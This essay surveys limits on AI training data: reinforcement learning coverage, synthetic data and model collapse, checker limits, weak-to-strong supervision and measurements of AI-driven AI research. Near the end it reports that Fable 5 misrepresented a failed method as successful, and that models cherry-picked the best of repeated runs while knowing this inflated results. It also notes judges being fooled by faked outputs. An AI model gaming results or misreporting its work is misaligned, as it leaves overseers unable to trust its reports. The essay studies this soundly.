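Cai and colleagues tried to get models to solve problems they had never solved. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed to solve them. They then chose ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it hadn't solved in 256, each time picking those closest to the cutoff. The researchers trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to these 20 problems, then used ordinary GRPO on a wider set. They repeated the process three times, choosing new problems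 as the model improved.

Across five models and three mathematics tests, this method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This is good evidence that training can expand the range of problems a model solves, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can do so by itself, because some of the new ideas presumably came from the teacher's solutions. Still, 20 solutions a round is very few, so a little outside help may be enough to get a model started on problems where it would otherwise earn no reward.

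Longer training may also help. Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems models could solve. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, however, coverage fell as training went on. These results can both be right, because the quality and variety of the problems probably matter more than the number of training steps. Yue and colleagues left open whether training on a larger scale would eventually enable a model to surpass its base model.

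### Tasks that are hard to repeat

Besides a verifier, a model needs to be able to try the task many times. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel asks why models were slower to learn to use ordinary computer applications than to write code. It is easy to check whether a model ordered the right item or submitted a tax return. But while a developer can give each of a thousand copies of a model its own copy of the same programming project, those thousand models can't practise buying the same item on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them.

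Patel calls tasks that allow this kind of mass practice "grindable". Developers can make computer use more grindable by building replicas of popular websites and applications, but other skills have no such solution. Patel expects rapid progress in computer use once AI can build those replicas itself. He also mentions other reasons for its slow start, including a shortage of good visual training data.

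| Task | How to check the result | Cost of another attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A game of Go | The rules decide the winner | A minute or two of computation |
| A programming task | Run the tests | Another copy of the project |
| Ordering from a website | See whether the right item was ordered | Low on a replica, high on the real site |
| Testing a drug | Compare patients in a trial | Months or years, and new patients |
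| Winning an election | Count the votes | Years, under different conditions |
| Writing a good novel | Readers disagree | Cheap to write, slow to judge |

An election has a definite result, but nobody can rerun the campaign a thousand times, changing one speech in one town, to see whether that speech affected the outcome. Patel's similar examples are building a company, winning court cases and trading profitably. He concludes that AI will need to learn such skills from a small amount of messy experience, which current training methods do badly. This is a serious objection to Silver and Sutton's programme, because the real world provides plenty of grounded rewards but few chances to repeat the same situation. A company might still learn a lot by pooling the experience of millions of users, each in a slightly different situation.

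Robotics provides a small example of learning from few attempts when good human examples are missing. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) studied three tasks that people controlling a robot remotely managed at most once in ten attempts, such as carrying a plate of tomatoes without spilling them. The operators could say what went wrong even when they couldn't avoid it. An AI coding agent wrote software that blocked or adjusted risky movements, then revised it after seeing recordings of the attempts. With this software, the operators succeeded in 70 to 90 percent of attempts. Robots trained on the recordings succeeded in 60 to 70 percent with the software still active.

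This was still a form of imitation, and there were few attempts. But the robots learned tasks their operators could hardly perform unaided. Training on both failed and successful attempts also worked better than training on successes alone.

AI companies may not need a verifier for every skill if training on checkable tasks also improves performance on uncheckable ones. Patel describes this as the main bet the leading companies are making. A model that practises millions of tasks in thousands of simulated settings might learn general habits, such as noticing mistakes and persisting for weeks, that would also help it run a business.

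There is good evidence of transfer between similar tasks. Yue and colleagues trained a model for 150 steps on one collection of mathematics problems, and its score on a different mathematics test rose from 34.5 to 74.4 percent. Some of that gain may have come from learning to present answers properly, since base models often write disorganised responses. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, practice on single operations helped with chains of up to five operations. Neither experiment tested transfer to a task without clear answers.

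The high scores of OpenAI's reasoning models on the Epoch index of benchmarks suggest fairly broad gains. But benchmarks require answers that can be scored, so they are a poor guide to skills that nobody knows how to score. Patel takes as a warning a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that models trained on shorter texts may get worse on longer ones. If training on short tasks doesn't transfer well to long ones, training on office exercises might not transfer to founding a company. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and he says that the wider question of transfer is an open empirical one.

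If transfer falls short, models might have to keep learning after their release, as Silver and Sutton propose. Patel compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship. He estimates that companies use 30 to 50 percent of their computing power to run models for users, and argues that almost none of that experience improves the models' weights. Optimists reply that a model may not need to change its weights if it can keep six months of work in its prompt. Patel doubts this would be enough, because the prompt would have to keep growing, and lessons from one customer's work would never reach the model everyone else uses.

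## Training models on text written by models

A model that practises with a verifier is learning from text it wrote itself. Developers also have models write text for training other models, often without a verifier. Sutton considers this a big mistake, while Musk thinks AI training has no alternative. The evidence doesn't fully support either view, because "synthetic data" covers methods that use very different inputs.

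### Four ways to make training text

In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to a large set of prompts and trains another model, usually a smaller one, on those answers. The result is a cheaper model with much of the stronger one's ability. The smaller model can also learn more from each token than it would from human text, because the stronger model can supply a probability for every possible next token, while human text records only the one that came next. The loss has the same form as in pretraining, with the stronger model in place of human writers, so an exact copy of the stronger model would have the lowest possible loss. Distillation can explain how a company catches up, but not how the strongest model got ahead. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that the major companies routinely distil their biggest models into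 cheaper ones, and that Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of illicitly training on its models' outputs.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite ordinary web pages as clear prose like Wikipedia's, or as questions and answers. The facts still came from the original pages. The researchers also had the model write textbooks, giving it only topics taken from web pages, so it had to supply the explanations, examples and exercises itself. Such a textbook can contain only what the model has already learned, right or wrong.

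A third method is to have a model write problems and solutions, then keep only those that a verifier accepts. Transformer describes companies doing this with mathematics, and *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) gives DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode as an example that relies on running tests. This method usually discards failed attempts, whereas reinforcement learning trains the model to avoid them. But developers can use the checked solutions to train any later model.

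In iterated distillation, a model first works on each problem for a long time, writing out its reasoning or comparing many attempts, and is then trained to give the final result immediately. AlphaGo Zero's network learned this way from its own search. A language model that can multiply four-digit numbers only by writing out the steps might learn to give the product immediately. It could then use multiplication as one step in a longer calculation, solve harder problems in the same amount of thinking time, and learn to give those answers immediately too.

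This works only if thinking for longer gives better answers, because otherwise training reinforces mistakes. A network also does a fixed amount of computation before each token, so it can't learn to give every answer immediately. Even when it could give an answer immediately, it may not learn to do so through ordinary training, as the multiplication experiments showed.

### Model collapse

The best-known warning about synthetic data concerns models trained only on earlier models' output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe how such models gradually lose information about the original data, a process they named "model collapse". Rare cases disappear first, and eventually the output bears little resemblance to what people wrote. This happens mainly because every dataset is a finite sample, so each generation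 loses a little of the information in the previous one.

A normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, shows the effect without any of the complications of language. Draw $n$ numbers from one with variance $\sigma^2$. The standard maximum-likelihood fit uses the mean of those numbers, and the average of their squared distances from that mean, as the new distribution's mean and variance. But the numbers always lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is slightly too small on average:

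$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2] = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\sigma^2$$

With 100 numbers, the expected loss of variance is 1 percent. If we repeatedly draw 100 new numbers from the latest fitted distribution and fit again, the expected variance after 100 rounds is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent, of the original. With 10,000 numbers a round, it would still be 99 percent.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the bias but doesn't prevent the collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) analyses this corrected version. The variance in every run eventually shrinks to zero, over a number of rounds roughly proportional to the sample size. The expected variance, which is the average across runs, stays constant only because a few runs become very spread out. With 100 numbers a round, a typical run has lost nearly two thirds of its variance after 100 rounds.

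Text loses rare words in a similar way. If a word appears once in a collection of text, a model that has learned its frequency perfectly still has a 37 percent chance of leaving it out of a new collection of the same length. A successor trained only on the new collection can't bring the word back. Suresh and colleagues show that, in a simple model of word frequencies, the time it takes to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often people originally used it. A word that appeared 1,000 times would almost certainly survive 100 rounds of training and writing.

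Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. After further training on Wikipedia articles, it had a perplexity of 34. They then had it write a continuation for every passage in the training set, trained a new copy on those continuations, and repeated the process. Without any of the original text, later generations had perplexities 20 to 28 points worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model trained on continuations wrote about a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

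### What changes when the human text stays

Developers have little reason to delete the human text they already have. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared replacing old data with adding to it. They trained small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and a freshly initialised model then trained either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far, including the originals. The loss on the original kind of story rose with every generation when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to them.

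GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the starting stories, so "real data" in this experiment means only the data that came first, not text written by humans. This doesn't undermine the comparison.

A simple average shows why accumulation helps. Suppose a model estimates the average of all its data, and each generation adds an equally large batch drawn around the current estimate. The new batch is centred on that estimate, so it can shift it only through random sampling error. If the batch replaces everything else, the whole error goes into the next estimate. If it is the $i$-th batch in a growing collection, only $1/i$ of the error does, which adds $1/i^2$ to the expected squared error. Even after endless generations, the total can't exceed

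$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 1.64$$

times the first model's error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the error also stays bounded in linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship. They considered a third option too, which discards the original data but makes each synthetic batch larger than the last. In the simple case, with the same amount of noise in every data point, the expected squared errors compare as follows.

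| Models in the chain | Latest batch only | Synthetic only, with growing batches | Everything kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

So more synthetic data is a poor substitute for keeping the original data. *Context Collapse* (2026) found the same in the bell-curve example, where the variance still shrinks to zero unless the sample size grows faster than linearly with the number of rounds.

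Keeping all the earlier data when adding synthetic data doesn't always stop models from getting worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that image models trained on photographs of faces still got slowly worse, and seemed to stop producing details such as glasses. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that keeping earlier data protects models that meet certain mathematical conditions, but that other models can still collapse badly. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reports that mixing in synthetic data makes models worse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that the effect can be greater in larger models.

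The papers disagree partly because they define collapse differently. *Strong Model Collapse* holds the total amount of data fixed, so each synthetic example replaces a real one, and tests whether the result is any worse than with real data alone. Gerstgrasser and colleagues test whether the error keeps growing. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers, and describe two teams who disagreed about whether the same graph showed collapse. They argue that the most alarming predictions assume developers discard all their earlier data, but still consider the loss of rare material a real danger.

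Web pages raise a harder problem, because developers can't reliably tell which ones a model wrote. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies bell curves fitted to a growing, unlabeled mix of real and synthetic numbers. If every new batch contains a fixed share of real data, however small, the estimates eventually converge on the truth. They still converge if that share falls towards zero slowly enough.

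The error can fall very slowly, though, when most of the new data is synthetic. While less than half of each new batch is synthetic, halving the expected squared error takes about twice as much data, the same as with real data alone. When 90 percent is synthetic, it takes 32 times as much, and at 99 percent about $10^{15}$ times. Training on a web that was 99 percent model-written might never ruin a model, but new pages would hardly improve it unless developers could pick out the human-written ones. Turgeman and Tirer trained image models on mixed data, and the results followed the theory fairly closely, except that models trained with a large synthetic share eventually stopped improving.

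### Filtering the output

Developers can also throw out bad synthetic text before training on it. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) measured the effect on an arithmetic task. One network generated 10 million examples, 50 times as many as it had learned from, and a second network trained on them. Without any checking, the second network did worse than the first. When a perfect verifier chose the examples, the second network's accuracy nearly doubled. The second network overtook the first when the verifier scored about 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 means choosing at random and 1 means making no mistakes.

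A biased verifier creates a subtler problem, which is a simple case of the checker limit. Suppose a model is learning a number whose true value is 2.0, and a verifier whose estimate is 2.1 rejects examples that are too far from that estimate. Over many rounds, a model that starts at 2.5 will improve until it settles at 2.1, but a model that starts at 2.02 will get worse as it moves to 2.1. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for linear regression. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model settles, but not the value it settles at.

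A weak model can still improve a lot by training on its own output if a verifier filters it. Yi and colleagues trained an image model on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output, keeping only the images a verifier accepted. Its digits came to look about as sharp as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, they degraded badly. The improvement came from the verifier's knowledge, which the model received through the decisions to accept or reject each image.

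A model that filters its own output may add no knowledge by doing so. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) argues that such a filter has the same blind spots as the writer. A model that has learned a false rumour as fact will both write it down and approve it. But an outside reviewer doesn't always help. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), models from four families were trained repeatedly on their own programs. After five rounds, all of them scored below their starting point on two programming tests, whether they or an outside reviewer had checked the programs. Presumably the reviews let through too many flawed programs, or too many correct ones that were alike.

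### Can a model create information?

A more general objection says that none of this can add anything, because a model can't put information into its text that wasn't in its sources. Information theory has a theorem that seems to prove it. Mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, measures how much knowing $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. Let $W$ be some fact about the world, $X$ the human text and $Y$ synthetic text produced from $X$ alone. The data processing inequality states that

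$$I(W;Y) \le I(W;X)$$

Suppose the human text narrows a compound's melting point to eight equally likely values. Choosing the right one takes three more bits of information ($\log_2 8$). Rewriting, summarising or reasoning about the text cannot supply those bits, but measuring the melting point could.

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) doubt that models can improve by training on model output alone. They point out that a model trained perfectly on its predecessor's output would be the same model again. Imperfect training would produce a different model, but nothing ensures that it would be better. A system that both proposes changes and judges them may only become more consistent with itself. To improve, it needs a standard outside its current beliefs, such as an experiment, a proof checker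 or a performance test.

That is a good argument against a closed loop, but Zenil and colleagues don't claim it rules out self-improvement. The outside standard needn't involve people, and they accept that a machine running its own experiments could meet it. They say leading systems such as Fable and Astra already combine language models with other methods of building and testing explicit models, which means these systems are no longer the purely statistical ones that the paper's title describes.

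The inequality also doesn't account for the computation needed to derive one thing from another. A 600-digit number determines its prime factors, so by this measure a list of them adds no information, even though it would be useful to anyone who needed them. Likewise, a theorem adds no information to the axioms it follows from. For a reader with limited time, working out what a text implies can be just as valuable as learning something new.

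Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of information that takes this into account, which they call epiplexity. Imagine describing a dataset in two parts, first a program that predicts the data, then whatever details the program fails to predict. Among programs that run within a time limit $T$, choose the one that makes the whole description shortest:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\;\Big\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}$$

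The length of the program, $|P^*|$, is the epiplexity. It measures how much structure a learner with that much computing time can find. The second term measures what still looks random to that learner. A page of coin flips has almost no epiplexity because no program can predict it. One sentence repeated a thousand times also has almost none, because a very short program can produce it. Unlike ordinary information, epiplexity can increase when a computer processes data.

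Computation can create something worth learning, but it can just as easily produce trivial patterns or noise. Finzi and colleagues showed this with rows of 64 cells, each containing 0 or 1. They applied a simple rule 48 times to random starting rows and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With one rule, the models learned the pattern almost at once. With another, the results looked random and the models made no progress. With a third, the models kept improving as they trained with more computation, and they learned much more structure. The programs for the three rules were about equally short and ran for the same number of steps.

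Even changing the order of a text can affect how much a model learns from it. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games, with the final position placed either before or after the moves. Both versions contain the same information. When the position came first, the moves were harder to predict, but the models learned more structure. This suggests that rewriting human text can make it more instructive without adding any facts. However, epiplexity measures only how much a model learns, not whether what it learns is useful.

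Verifiers help in a similar way. A proof checker only applies fixed rules, so it adds no new facts about the world. But if one in 1,000 attempted proofs is valid, identifying it gives a model about ten bits ($\log_2 1{,}000$) that it couldn't easily have worked out for itself. An experiment can also add information about the world, such as the missing three bits about the melting point. The data processing inequality doesn't apply to text that includes the experiment's result, because that text no longer comes from the human text alone.

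### Synthetic data in current models

Developers use a lot of synthetic data, but the leading companies rarely publish how much. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls it a central ingredient of training. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that the developers of Kimi and Grok have spent heavily on rewriting text and that OpenAI presented synthetic data as a key innovation in GPT-5. Kang and colleagues note that Microsoft pioneered training on synthetic textbooks with its Phi models, and that Meta gave Llama 4 synthetic reasoning examples in a separate stage after pretraining. Transformer cites guesses that companies use about 20 percent of their computing power to generate data, which would be worth billions of dollars a year at each company.

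Kang and colleagues ran the most thorough public comparison of human, synthetic and mixed text for pretraining. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, and measured each model's loss on a varied collection of other text. Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote the synthetic text.

| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
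| All rewritten pages | No faster |
| One third rewritten pages, two thirds web text | Same loss 5 to 10 times sooner with large amounts of data |
| All synthetic textbooks | Notably worse |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web text | Worse |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web text | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

Mixtures of human and synthetic text did better than purely synthetic text of the same kind, and the best share of rewritten text was usually around 30 percent. This contradicts the strongest claim about model collapse, that even a little synthetic text does harm, but the result covers only one generation of training. The textbook results look more like the collapse that theorists predicted, perhaps because the model supplied the textbooks' content.

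The web text in the comparison was also unfiltered, so some of the benefit of rewriting may have come from cleaning up bad pages. Developers could also get that benefit by selecting better human text. Distillation may have contributed too, with the rewrites passing on some of what Mistral had learned from its own large training set. If that were the main reason, a more knowledgeable model should have produced better training text. When Kang and colleagues used Llama 3 models to rewrite text, the 8-billion-parameter model did produce better training text than the 3-billion-parameter one. But the 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion-parameter one, and its Wikipedia-style text was consistently worse.

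If frontier models could also reach the same loss with a fifth to a tenth of the text, a shortage would come about two or three years later, assuming training sets kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. But Kang and colleagues found that larger models benefited less from synthetic text and tolerated a smaller share of it, and their largest model was far smaller than frontier models.

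## Whether progress slows above the level of the best human work

The rewriting experiments began with pages that people had written. Once a model does a job better than anyone who has written about it, better examples have to come from somewhere else. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers what it calls a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research inside a data centre and improve the software much faster than anyone can add chips. It concludes that data shortages would slow the explosion but wouldn't stop it from accelerating.

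### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought distinguishes three things developers may lack. Quantity means more of what they already have, such as more encyclopedia articles. Quality means better examples of a skill the data already covers, such as an expert's worked solution in place of a student's. Coverage means examples of skills the data leaves out. For instance, a developer may have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of the steps an analyst took to build one.

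Forethought expects the quantity of data to matter least during the explosion. Software progress largely consists of getting the same ability from less computation and data, and researchers can reuse one dataset for every experiment. Forethought concedes that some new methods help only in larger training runs. If methods improved only half as fast when computation stayed constant, the explosion could well fail to accelerate, though Forethought counts this as a shortage of chips rather than data.

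Data quality is a bigger problem because developers have so far raised it by drawing on skill that already exists in people or in things they have made. They have thrown out bad web pages, had models rewrite decent ones, and paid experts. OpenAI's Project Mercury reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Scale AI, which sells training data, has moved from crowds of casual workers to specialists with credentials. The startup Mechanize turns real software into exercises for reinforcement learning. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can easily get this way.

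Above the level of the best human work, models have to make better examples than any they were trained on. They can do this by iterated distillation or by setting themselves exercises that require better software than anyone has written. Both methods take a lot of computation.

Forethought thinks the extra difficulty would lengthen every step by about the same proportion. Suppose that without this difficulty, the first improvement would take 12 months and each later improvement of the same size would take half as long as the one before. The total would be 12 + 6 + 3 + …, or 24 months. If every step takes 50 percent longer, the total rises to 36 months, but each step still takes half as long as the previous one.

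This depends on the handicap staying constant. Let each step take a fraction $r$ of the time of the one before, and let the handicap grow by a factor $h$ at every step. Step $n$ then takes

$$t_n = t_1\,(rh)^{\,n-1}$$

and progress accelerates only if $rh < 1$. If $r$ is 0.5, the handicap would have to double at every step to prevent acceleration. If $r$ is 0.8, growth of 25 percent a step is enough. Forethought expects a constant handicap because human examples are missing at every stage above the ceiling, so doing without them should cost about the same each time. That is plausible for producing examples. It is less plausible for judging them, which may get harder the further the work goes beyond what anyone understands.

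Forethought also points out that data in many areas has been close to the ceiling for some time. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

### Inventions without textbooks

The essay's other main concern is that too little may be written about what AI systems invent. Current models understand the transformer, the network design behind most of them, because millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs describe or use it. The paper that introduced it would not have been enough. If an AI system invents something as important, the only text about it will be what that system writes. Because models need far more examples than people do, an AI that understood existing techniques as well as people do might understand its own inventions less well than they do.

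Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". Developers could address it by having models write a large and varied literature on each new technique, or by improving how efficiently models learn. Once models learn as efficiently as people do, the tax should disappear, so Forethought expects it to delay the explosion early on and then stop mattering. Forethought would be surprised if the tax and the loss of human examples together made the explosion take more than twice as long.

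The premise that models learn inefficiently seems sound for now. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark that uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience, and reported that they struggle to. The prediction that this weakness will disappear is much less certain. Forethought bases it partly on the fact that people learn efficiently, which shows that efficient learning is possible but not how long AI researchers, human or artificial, would take to achieve it.

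### The price of expert examples

Forethought's confidence applies to the period after AI can do AI research about as well as people. Forethought accepts that data shortages might significantly delay that point, because developers have plenty of code but few records of good judgment about which experiments to run. People who expect a stronger bottleneck focus on the period before that point.

Developers are already spending heavily to get past any such slowdown. Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions on computation. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel expects the companies that sell this data to earn tens of billions soon. These sellers' job listings ask for lawyers to write realistic merger documents and consultants to write sample market research. Patel notes that GRPO, a reinforcement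 learning method, has a model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice. He thinks models will need huge numbers of expert demonstrations in every field, because if a model never succeeds at a task, there are no successful attempts to reinforce.

More money may not produce the data much faster. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training exercises for several leading developers, told Transformer that expertise is the main constraint. His company needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and the supply of good ones is limited. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argued that much of what AI research requires has never been written down, including how to run a huge computing cluster or coordinate dozens of projects. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and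 narrated their work, he expects collecting the recordings would take months and the first attempt to train on them would fail. Such delays could make an explosion take several years longer.

Forethought is more optimistic about recordings. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. A company might refuse to share knowledge that gives it an advantage, but Forethought thinks AI developers could pay well for that knowledge or train a model that only that company may use.

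The disagreement is partly about timing. Forethought assumes that the explosion has already produced a way of learning efficiently from messy recordings, while Reed describes the stage before that. Forethought argues that such a method, developed on digital tasks, would probably work on physical ones, since the AlphaZero method mastered both chess and Go and the transformer handles images as well as text. These examples show that a method can transfer, but they are weak evidence that it can be efficient everywhere, because AlphaZero needed millions of practice games for each new game.

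Patel's argument also bears more on how fast models reach expert level than on whether they stop there. AlphaGo was first trained on human games and still beat the best players. But the rules of Go determined who had won each game.

### When checking is easier than doing

Finding an exam timetable for 500 courses that never puts a student in two rooms at once may take days of computation, but a clerk can easily check a proposed timetable by going through the students one at a time. Experts can therefore set problems they couldn't solve themselves, which is why Forethought thinks quality won't stop improving at the level of the best human work.

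The checker limit applies when an answer comes without evidence that is easier to follow than the work itself. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. People couldn't reliably tell whether the code did what the user wanted or was safe to run. Tests can show that a program works in the cases they cover, but a case that nobody thought to test might trigger a harmful feature.

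Judging can also require the same skills as doing the work. The Remote Labor Index has AI systems attempt 240 paid freelance projects, such as floor plans and jewellery designs, and people decide whether a client would accept the results. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, researchers tried replacing those people with AI judges, which scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model of the building was flawed. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it to notice the flaws, and operating such software is current AI systems' weakest skill.

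The AI judges did rank the systems in the right order. Reinforcement learning often needs only relative scores, so a judge that overrated everything equally would do little harm. But if a judge accepts faked pictures, training would teach the model to fake them more often.

A checker also has to be more accurate as good solutions become rarer. Suppose a judge accepts 99 percent of good solutions and 5 percent of bad ones. If a fraction $p$ of all solutions are good, the fraction of accepted solutions that are good is

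$$\frac{0.99\,p}{0.99\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)}$$

| Good solutions, as a share of all | Good solutions, as a share of those accepted |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

The same judge is excellent on routine work but nearly useless on the hardest problems. A proof checker doesn't have this weakness because it accepts no invalid proofs, even when valid ones are rare.

Research papers have no such checker. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes how NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. If experts judge human-written papers this inconsistently, training a model to satisfy them could easily teach it to write papers that only look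 good.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Flawed judgments might still be enough if a capable model learns more from them than the judges know. Burns and colleagues tested this by having weak models stand in for people. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the stronger model on correct answers. They measured how much of the difference the student made up:

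$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{score with correct answers} - \text{weak teacher's score}}$$

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student scores 75 percent, and the same student would have scored 90 percent if trained on correct answers, the student has recovered half the gap between 60 and 90. A student that copied all its teacher's mistakes would recover none of it.

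On 22 sets of questions about language, ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was a GPT-2-level model. The researchers think this happens because the stronger model has already learned most of what the task requires during pretraining, so the labels only need to indicate which task to do. They then added a term to the loss that reinforced the student's confident answers, even where these disagreed with the labels. With the weakest teachers, this raised the typical recovery from about 25 to nearly 80 percent.

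On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40 percent of the gap when the teacher was only slightly weaker, but almost nothing with the weakest teachers. They did worst at predicting which of several chatbot responses people would prefer, usually recovering only about 10 percent of the gap and hardly ever more than 20 percent.

That last task matters most for the checker limit, because developers use such predictions to reward models for work that no program can grade. The good results on language questions may also be too encouraging. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of human writing about ethics and common sense, so the right answers were already familiar to it. A model doing work beyond any person's ability would have no such writing to learn from.

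Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wen and others in which a team of AI agents outperformed human experts at finding methods for training a strong model with a weak one's labels. But the agents received an automatic score for how well each method worked, and calculating that score required knowing the right answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that AI can improve a measurable quantity than that people can supervise models whose work they can't check.

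### How well AI improves AI

If better AI systems speed up AI research, they might overcome the shortages of data and good checkers, and progress above the human level might not slow. The most detailed outside study of whether such a speedup is happening is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. METR's researchers had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff.

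METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4.

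METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of it. If that guess is right and the rate has doubled, then without that help Anthropic would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before. The newsletter thezvi quotes METR's finding that nothing it saw, including the supply of data, seemed likely to prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR wasn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

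Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more reasons for caution: progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look better by comparison, and the index covers tasks that are easy to check. The index therefore can't show whether progress is also accelerating where the checker limit should apply.

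AI has done much worse on tests of whether it can do research by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which asks a model to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen. The paper's technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

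On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. Allowing for the fact that it slowed training, it achieved 15 percent, apparently by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method achieved nothing, though Fable 5 implied otherwise in its report. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments and kept the best results. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean, so a useless method can look like an improvement. The models' reasoning showed that they knew this. Researchers who used such agents would have to check all the agents' results, which would take up some of the time saved.

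Epoch AI later tested newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5 also fell short when researchers gave it the paper. This roughly fits Forethought's paradigm tax, since a single paper wasn't enough for a model to use a new technique well. But Owen and Bye think the models struggled both to come up with ideas and to carry them out, and InnovationEval has so far tested only one technique.

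Kirgis and colleagues ran a more open-ended test. They took the research questions from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public and gave each to an agent running Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, both clear rejections.

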